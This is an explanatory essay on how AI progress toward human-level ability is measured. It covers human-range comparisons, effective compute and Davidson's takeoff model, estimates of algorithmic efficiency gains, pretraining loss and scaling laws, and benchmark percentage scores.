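AI Impacts dates machines reaching the top of the human range to 1994 for draughts, 2006 for chess, 2015 for labelling photographs and 2017 for Go. An average over these tasks would rise gradually for more than two decades. AI would reach human level at the start of that period if matching people at one task were enough, and at the end if it had to match them at all of them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the same difficulty in the futurist Ray Kurzweil's account of narrow AI. Such a system ranks below humans on a single scale of intelligence even if it beats them at its own task, because humans can do so many other things. The scale therefore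 combines how well a system does something with how many things it can do. Davidson's measure, the share of tasks AI can automate, treats the approach to human level as a period rather than a single crossing.

*Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, warns that people use "human-level" in various ways, and the choice of human can change the date when AI reaches that level by decades. If chess programs had improved at exactly 43 points a year from 1957, they would have passed the average player around 1973, professional level around 1990 and the best human in 2006. Researchers often cannot make even this rough an estimate. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers have tested programs only against experts on some tasks, so nobody knows when AI passed the average person. An organisation is a still harder standard, because its members can divide up a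 problem and check each other's work.

The date at which AI reaches human level also depends on the rules of the comparison. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong StarCraft professional in 2018, but Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, points out that the program compares less favourably if it may not issue commands faster than a human can. More thinking time can also help one side more than the other. Limiting the cost of the hardware changes the date as well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 on purpose-built hardware, but according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Shredder 9 surpassed human level on an ordinary processor only in 2005. Which date to use depends on whether the question is when a machine could first beat the champion or when most players could own such a machine.

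Eye disease detection is measured by sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes a grader catches, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes the grader correctly clears. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, puts the average ophthalmologist at 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. An algorithm from 1996 scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it was ahead on sensitivity but well behind on specificity. Google's 2016 algorithm reached 97.5% and 93.4%, still slightly behind on specificity. Johnson nevertheless counts it as on a par with experts because it matched eight of them in a direct comparison. He says AI took about ten years to cross the human range, although these two algorithms are 20 years apart.

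An algorithm that passes human level on one set of images may not do so on another. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and most algorithms did no better than human graders. The ImageNet result is also in doubt. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, reports a later study that accepted several correct labels per photograph and separated objects from living things, whose categories are finer-grained. On the objects, the median human scored 99% and the best model 95%. Many of the original human "errors" came from not knowing the names of dog breeds. According to MIT's *Image recognition accuracy*, another reason good scores did not carry over to real applications is that researchers had almost entirely ignored how difficult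 each image was for people.

### Above the human range

Once AI outperforms every human, its percentile stays at 100% however much it improves. Scores based on human answers can also hide improvement, though less obviously. In the eye-disease studies, the answer key is the pooled opinion of several experts. If the panel were wrong about 3% of images, for example, a system that is always right would score 97%. A system that repeats the panel's errors but disagrees with it on a different 3% of images would get the same score. The better system would lose points for seeing disease that the experts missed. Measures based on how long skilled people need for a task have a similar limit when no person can finish the task.

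Chess avoids this problem because the rules decide who won. Machines can play each other, so their ratings can keep rising without any comparison to humans. The human level on this scale has also moved, though. AI Impacts thinks the record human rating of 2882 is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, since top players learn from them.

The rules of draughts also settle who wins, but the best possible result against a perfect opponent is a draw. In 2007 researchers worked out how either side can guarantee one from the starting position. A program could still improve at beating players who make mistakes.

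## Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the FLOP, each FLOP counts double. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

The adjustment avoids part of the rescaling problem. To compare two algorithms, an analyst only has to recognise that they reach the same performance, whether that is measured in Elo points or percentages. The ratio between them is then calculated from FLOP, which have a true zero. But effective compute measures training, and ten times the training needn't produce ten times the ability. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate would take roughly 90 times as much training compute.

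Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(spending)

Suppose that in one year software becomes 3 times as efficient, a dollar buys 1.3 times as many FLOP, and spending rises 3.85-fold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold, or 0.48 + 0.11 + 0.59 = 1.18 orders of magnitude.

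### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson treats takeoff as movement along this axis, so its length in years is roughly the distance divided by the average speed. He guesses that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10³² FLOP to train AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP to train AI that could perform all of them. The distance is therefore four orders of magnitude.

Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for that figure is weak, and he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's. If crossing the gap takes two more improvements as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the distance is about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with brains gives a shorter distance. People with 10% bigger brains score about five IQ points higher, and extrapolating this relationship a long way suggests that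 a tenfold bigger brain would be enough to cross the gap. A tenfold bigger model might need 100 times the training compute, or two orders of magnitude more.

The brain comparison assumes that intelligence varies along one dimension. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives a reason to doubt this. Machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, but the methods used don't bring anyone close to automating the rest. AI could likewise automate 20% of cognitive tasks through its particular strengths and still be very far from automating the others. On the other hand, the tasks within a job are so entangled that automating only some of them is awkward, and AI that can do 20% of the work may already be nearly good enough to do all of it.

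Davidson first estimates speed from human investment alone. At first effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, because developers can devote a rising share of the world's chips to the largest run. Once they can't raise that share, growth falls to about 0.4. At an average of 0.5, growing by four orders of magnitude takes eight years. In his full simulation, additional bottlenecks lengthen this to about 12 years, and the work done by AI then cuts it to about five. The three-year median comes from running the simulation many times with different inputs. In some of those runs the gap is narrower, and in some AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

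AI feeds back into all three factors. It does some of the research that improves software and chips, and it raises economic output, which leaves more money for training. If AI takes over a share *x* of research tasks and merely matches the people it replaces, those people can work on the remaining tasks, and research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*), or 1.25 when *x* is 20%. Even with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, Davidson's best guess is only 1/(1 − *x*)³, or about 1.95, because the remaining human tasks still limit progress. He also includes limits from equipment and from the computing that software experiments need. The feedback shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

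Astral Codex Ten reports that changing most of the inputs moves the date of human-level AI but doesn't remove the late acceleration. However, the inputs are guesses, and takeoff speed depends heavily on one of them, the compute required for AI that can do everything. If that were 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, Davidson's probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year would rise from about 25% to about 40%.

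### How fast algorithms improve

Davidson deliberately chose a slow rate of algorithmic progress, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, or growing about 1.3-fold a year. Most published estimates are much higher.

The best-known one comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and error at predicting text. Then they fitted an equation of this form:

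error = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text and t is the publication date. As algorithms improve, the effective values of N and D grow at annual rates *a* and *b*. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate *a* + *b*. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to annual gains of 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold.

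A simpler method is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. But the measured rate depends heavily on the level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 20 days for 88%. The second rate would mean a gain of about 250,000-fold a year, which is not credible. Few models reach the highest scores, so a trend line fitted to their results can have almost any slope.

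The same difficulty affects language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives direct estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and calls the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the same method to models from 2023 to 2025. The median across capability levels is 16-fold a year, and the subjectively weighted mean is about 60-fold. The researcher expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

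"Catch-up" progress is a reduction in the compute needed to match what somebody has already achieved. It indicates how quickly smaller developers can follow, but the leader's speed depends on how much new algorithms add to the largest runs. The MIRI figure also includes post-training, the further training after a model has learned to predict text, which Ho and colleagues leave out. The performance measures differ too, which matters because developers can aim at popular benchmarks more easily than at general text prediction.

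Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold growth a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 study, accepts the serious criticism that the study's equation assumes every laboratory has equally good algorithms on a given date. If the laboratories with the most compute have better or worse algorithms than the others, the equation will misattribute some of the effect of algorithms to compute, or the reverse. The true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

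The table shows how much this disagreement matters. It gives the time needed to cross a 10,000-fold gap if physical training compute grows fivefold a year and none of the rates change during takeoff. The figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the feedback in Davidson's model.

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Growth in effective compute | Years to cross the gap |
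|---|---|---|---|
| None | For comparison | 5-fold | 5.7 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 15-fold | 3.4 |
| 6-fold | An intermediate value | 30-fold | 2.7 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 50-fold | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted mean | 300-fold | 1.6 |

A twentyfold disagreement about how fast algorithms improve changes the duration by a factor of about two, because the duration depends on the logarithm of the growth factor. Disagreement about the size of the gap in effective compute matters more. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a gap of one order of magnitude takes ten months to close, and one of eight orders of magnitude takes nearly seven years.

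### Gains that depend on scale

All these calculations assume that an algorithmic improvement saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, so one that halves the FLOP needed for a small training run also halves it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main algorithmic inventions of the past decade.

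Most of the inventions saved less than half the compute, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold saving over an LSTM, an older type of language model, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. That is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues get by extrapolating their trend from 2014 to 2023. Among the architectural changes, only the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage that grew with the size of the run. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high prediction error and 29-fold at a lower one.

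Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to the amounts of training compute used in 2023 and account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text, both of which help more as compute grows. For somebody still training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law would give. Much of the progress that seems to come from many new ideas could therefore come from a couple of ideas that helped more as training compute grew.

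This also makes the growth rate depend on the algorithm chosen as the baseline. For example, some modern Transformers run only part of the network on each piece of text. As the training runs in a series of these models grow, their efficiency advantage over an LSTM rises exponentially, by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold.

Changing the baseline is a rescaling, and it can spoil the division of distance by speed. Suppose, as an illustration, that a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows as the cube root of the compute C. A Transformer run is then worth

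LSTM-equivalent compute = k × C × C^(1/3) = k × C^(4/3)

A 10,000-fold increase in Transformer compute is a 215,000-fold increase in LSTM-equivalent compute. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms don't improve, this increase takes 5.7 years on either scale. But an analyst who combines the size of the increase on the Transformer scale with the growth rate on the LSTM scale will get 4.3 years. A similar mismatch could affect the table above, because Davidson states his gap in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while the threefold rate comes from models going back to 2012.

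Scale also matters for what automated research could achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts the usual formula, in which capability equals algorithms times training compute, with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises as well. When T reaches 20, capability is 400, whereas with the old algorithms it would have been 200. A sudden leap in AI-written algorithms would then wait for bigger training runs before it showed up as ability. The same paper offers a more optimistic reading, which is that researchers may have invented algorithms for large scales because they expected to have more compute. If compute stopped growing, they might look for improvements of a different kind.

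These experiments support only tentative conclusions. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude. LSTMs have also had much less tuning at scale than Transformers. The experiments don't test data selection, which could explain why catch-up progress has been so fast among smaller models.

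### What a single training figure misses

Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the measured progress. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, and a tenfold gain each year would make its training about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not that different. Developers now filter their text heavily and write some of it with other models. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues can't separate better data from better use of the same data, so their estimate of "algorithmic" progress includes both.

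Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on scores for its attempts at tasks, causes a different problem. Adding its FLOP to those of ordinary text prediction assumes that a FLOP of either kind adds the same capability, and there is no reason to expect that. Epoch AI says developers have published too little about post-training compute to establish a trend.

A trained model can also perform better by using more compute on each answer, which doesn't change its training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. This gain requires extra compute for every question. Two developers with identical training runs could therefore offer quite different abilities depending on how much compute they have for answering questions, even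 before counting how many copies each can run.

### Smooth inputs and sudden abilities

Like a plain FLOP count, effective compute has no maximum. It is calculated without comparing AI to people, so no point on the scale marks human level, and Davidson has to place his 20% and 100% milestones by judgement. Smooth growth in effective compute therefore doesn't show that AI is gaining abilities smoothly.

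According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson and the researchers at MIRI differ mainly over how steadily ability rises with compute. Davidson expects a fairly steady rise. MIRI's researchers think ability could jump, perhaps because somebody finds an approach that works much better than today's and makes the old compute estimates irrelevant. Effective compute can in principle count a better approach as a large increase in software quality, but it is undefined if no amount of compute would have brought the old algorithms to the same performance.

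Effective compute probably doesn't capture some gains in generality, which Ord treats as a separate kind of progress in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He guesses that language models are thousands of times more general than AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, though he says this is hard to quantify. More training on Go would have made AlphaZero better at Go without teaching it to discuss a contract. So even unlimited effective compute wouldn't necessarily give a system general ability if its training covered only a narrow task.

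Effective compute is also of little use for predicting particular dangers. Davidson's model can estimate when AI could readily automate 30% of research and development, but he says it can't predict when AI will become superhuman at deception or aware of its own situation. He does find it plausible that these abilities rise with the quantities he models.

### Forecasting from budgets

The case for effective compute is mostly practical. Companies plan their spending years ahead, so analysts can project physical compute before the systems exist. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's spending plans to forecast AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete.

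In their model, the horizon Y depends on effective compute, Y = F(A × C), where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A soon grows at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues then observe that compute and time horizons both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. This implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of horizons.

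They checked one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. Those trained with ten times the compute had horizons about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was nearly linear on logarithmic axes, with some flattening at the top. Combined with the historical trend, this slope implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. This estimate has a wide interval, from about 2 to 37, but unlike the estimate by Ho and colleagues, it includes post-training.

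OpenAI's plans implied that compute growth would slow from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model forecasts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for an 80% success rate is seven years. These forecasts assume that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a takeoff driven by AI systems improving software on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, and halving compute growth would still slow time-horizon growth by about 45%. Allowing AI to do the research would restore the feedback that shortens takeoff in Davidson's model.

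Governments can also regulate compute, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge the quality of a company's algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring has to cover increasing amounts of compute over time or begin with a wide scope. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in five years, or 10²¹ if they improve tenfold a year. Scale-dependent gains would slow this decline, because small developers would benefit less from each new algorithm. A limit on the size of training runs would then also slow algorithmic progress.

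## Pretraining loss and its link to useful abilities

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text, which is the most immediate result of training, whereas effective compute measures what goes into training. Developers track loss because it falls smoothly and they can forecast it from small runs before paying for a large one. Researchers disagree more about how closely it tracks useful abilities.

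### Cross-entropy loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss on that token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to it before the adjustment. The pretraining loss is the average of this loss over many tokens.

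If a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, the losses are 0.11, 0.69, 1.61 and 4.61, and their average is 1.75. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, 5.8, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among six tokens. Most of the loss comes from the least likely token. Doubling its probability to 0.02 would cut the average by 0.17, while raising the first token's probability to 1 would cut it by only 0.03.

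### How loss falls with scale

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this equation to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D again stand for parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and training text, here counted in tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can always know which word comes next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training.

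Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate as the budget increases. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, over seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

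The constants needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The corrected formula gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the original constants imply about 70. The table applies this formula to Chinchilla (second row) and to runs with less and more compute at the same ratio.

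| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²² | 22 billion | 0.44 trillion | 0.236 | 2.05 |
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.92 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.89 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only 2 to 4%, but it removes about a third of the part above the floor. Progress therefore appears to be levelling off on a chart of total loss, but it follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart of the part above the floor. Neither chart measures how much more useful the models are becoming. Even a fall of 0.05 per token makes a given passage of 1,000 tokens about 10²² times more probable.

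Nobody has observed the floor, so the amount of loss above it also depends on how the floor is estimated. A model with a loss of 1.95 is 0.26 above the original estimate of the floor, E, and 0.13 above the corrected one.

Researchers still use the formula, but with more reservations than in 2022. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five constants to new experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes the Chinchilla data well when fitted to all of it, but its forecasts of large runs from small ones get worse as the gap in compute widens.

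The 20-to-1 ratio has lost more of its practical importance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and that developers now train small models on far more text because small models are cheap to run. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses one such model, with 7 billion parameters and almost 600 training tokens per parameter. If the corrected formula applies to its data, a run at the 20-to-1 ratio could have reached the same loss with about 40% of the compute. Training compute alone is therefore an unreliable guide to loss.

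### Do abilities appear at a particular loss?

The best case for using loss as a capability axis comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saving a copy about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the copies on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks and plotted each score against the copy's loss. On each benchmark, the points from all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if their losses were equal. Another 28 models, each trained from scratch, gave the same result.

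On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and sets of maths word problems in English and Chinese), scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues still found this threshold on the two exams when they replaced right-or-wrong marking with measures such as the probability of the right answer. The scoring rule, a common explanation for sudden abilities, therefore doesn't seem to explain the threshold.

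If this holds generally, abilities may not improve smoothly even when loss does. The loss curve also gives little help in predicting when an ability will appear, because nobody can find a threshold by studying models that haven't reached it. Even a good guess at the threshold leaves a lot of uncertainty about timing. In the table above, Chinchilla's loss differs by 0.05 from that of a run with ten times the compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, misplacing a threshold by that much would shift the forecast by about 17 months.

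Du and colleagues used the same training text, tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) and model design throughout. A more recent study, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), varied model size and the method of stretching a limited supply of text, and again found that the results fell on a single curve.

### When loss and ability come apart

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, was too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

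The 39% figure is a fairly strict count. A task passes only if its score follows a nearly straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, so an ability that appears at a clear threshold fails. The figure measures how often somebody could have extrapolated scores from weaker models, and a task can fail even though loss strongly affects performance on it.

A second result from the same paper is harder to reconcile with using loss as a general measure of capability. When loss was measured on C4, a text collection, models trained on another collection called RedPajama appeared to do better at a given loss than models trained on C4 on CoQA, a question-answering test. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed. Small changes to a test also matter. Performance on one common-sense quiz rose and fell in one research group's experiments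 but improved steadily in another's, which used a different number of answer choices.

Models with equal loss can also differ in ability when the text and the test stay the same. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. Some had similar losses but different results on later tasks, and in three of the five groups, some models with lower loss did worse. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two designs for very deep models and reports that the one with slightly higher loss did better on tasks.

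One likely reason is that an average hides where the errors are. Average loss can fall by the same amount whether a model gets better at predicting recipes or proofs. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises standard forecasting methods for assuming that average loss is enough to predict performance on every task, and uses the losses on individual tokens instead.

These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues. Loss predicts ability well when a developer makes the same kind of model bigger or trains it for longer. Over several years, developers also change the data, the design and the training settings, so a chart of loss over a whole takeoff would include models that have different abilities at the same loss.

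### Predicting loss first and accuracy second

Developers who want to know how a large model will do on a task often make the forecast in two steps. Bhagia and colleagues used 16 small models, which cost about 1% as much compute as the two large models they wanted to predict. Step one uses the Hoffmann formula to predict the task loss, meaning the loss on the text of the correct answers. Step two converts it into accuracy with an S-curve:

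accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here k is negative, so accuracy rises as loss falls, from random guessing for weak models toward 100% for strong ones. On four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts for both large models were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy. The average error over all eight was about four points.

The next table shows where the error came from for the 7-billion-parameter model, with errors given as percentages of the true value. The third column uses the model's actual loss, so it includes only error from the second step.

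| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error of the whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

For OpenBookQA, nearly all the error came from converting loss into accuracy. The benchmark has only 500 questions, so its scores are noisy. The loss forecast for CommonsenseQA was poor, but it had a limited effect on the accuracy forecast because accuracy changes slowly with loss in that range. Errors in the loss forecast and the conversion to accuracy compounded on ARC-Challenge. They largely cancelled on BoolQ, so its good final forecast was partly luck.

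Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why the second step is difficult. Task loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose a bigger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 2% and that of a tempting wrong answer from 0.5% to 3%. Its loss improves, but it now gets the question wrong. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when Schaeffer and colleagues measured the probability relative to the other choices, and it fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong.

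Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy directly from training compute, without using the loss. Their forecasts for runs up to 6.7 times larger than those they fitted were off by two percentage points on average. Bhagia and colleagues had also tried to predict accuracy in a single step, with a different equation and a varying ratio of text to parameters, but their forecasts were off by more than 30 points, so the choice of equation evidently matters a great deal.

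The two-step method remains in use. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used it to predict a combined benchmark score of 0.384, and the model scored 0.387. That forecast relied on 17 tasks chosen by a filter, and averaging over them hides errors on individual tasks. A forecaster interested in one dangerous ability could not rely on this averaging.

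### Comparing models from different developers

Loss per token depends on how the tokeniser splits the text. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 600. If one tokeniser splits the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 250, the losses per token are 2.0 and 2.4, which fall on opposite sides of the 2.2 threshold even though the models predict the passage equally well. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the total loss by the passage's length in bytes, which is the same for both models.

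Loss comparisons also have to use the same text. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss on 19 kinds of text, and it ranged from 0.34 bits per byte on computer code to 1.11 on a collection of maths problems. The floor in the Hoffmann formula also changed, to about 1.87, when *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to training runs on C4.

Outsiders rarely know a model's pretraining loss. Du and colleagues could include Meta's LLaMA models because Meta had published their loss curves, but the Llama 2 paper had no such charts. Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover the Chinchilla losses from the colours of dots in a figure. Developers probably have little reason to publish losses, which mean little without the private training text and might help competitors work out their methods.

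Even full disclosure of pretraining losses would leave out what models learn afterwards. During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to check its calculations and abandon failed approaches while its loss on web pages stays the same or even rises, because success at the training tasks doesn't require good predictions of ordinary text. Du and colleagues tested models that hadn't had such training, and note that further training on instructions can raise scores on the same exams and maths problems. Two systems built from one pretrained model could therefore share a pretraining loss and differ greatly in what they can do.

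### Human level on the loss scale

People are bad at predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people read web text and guess each token before seeing it. The participants were right 29% of the time, against 56% for GPT-3. A model with 125 million parameters, small by current standards, beat every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, did no better than average.

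Some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar way tokenisers split words, because it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. Accuracy also isn't the same as loss, which is hard to measure in people because they would have to give probabilities for some 50,000 tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated it by asking 54 people how likely one token was compared with another. People did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, but the estimate is rough and partly reflects how badly people judge probabilities.

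GPT-2 nevertheless wrote less coherently than people do. A writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a low loss requires sensible probabilities for all plausible ones, including names and facts that few people know. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can predict the next token better than people can and still be poor at planning.

If takeoff were measured from when AI matched people at predicting text, it would have started by 2019, years before AI could do most paid work. Loss also doesn't give a useful end point, because the floor E is only the loss at which text can't be predicted any better, and there is no known loss at which a model would become superintelligent.

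## Percentage scores on benchmarks

Developers rarely publish a model's pretraining loss, but they announce almost every new model with percentage scores on benchmarks. A percentage is a bounded score, meaning it has a fixed minimum and maximum.

As with the chess program, steady gains in log-odds form an S-curve when plotted as percentages. If a system's odds of solving a typical problem start at 1 to 99 and improve tenfold each year, its score rises from 1% to 9%, then to 50%, 91% and 99%.

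Benchmark designers usually pick problems that current models fail, so scores on a new test tend to start at the flat bottom of the curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the rise in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-2 scored 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When the test came out in 2020, GPT-3 had the best score, 44%. GPT-4 had reached 86% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90% in 2025. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

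### Tasks with many steps

The S-curve gets steeper when a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, its chance of completing a 50-step task is *p*⁵⁰. Raising its accuracy per step from 90% to 99% therefore raises its completion rate from 0.5% to 60.5%.

The table shows an illustrative system whose error rate per step halves every year.

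| Year | Error per step | Log-odds of a correct step | Whole tasks completed | Log-odds of completing a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.4 | 0.001% | −11.2 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 2 | 5% | 2.9 | 7.7% | −2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3.7 | 28% | −0.9 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 4.4 | 53% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.63% | 5.1 | 73% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.31% | 5.8 | 86% | 1.8 |
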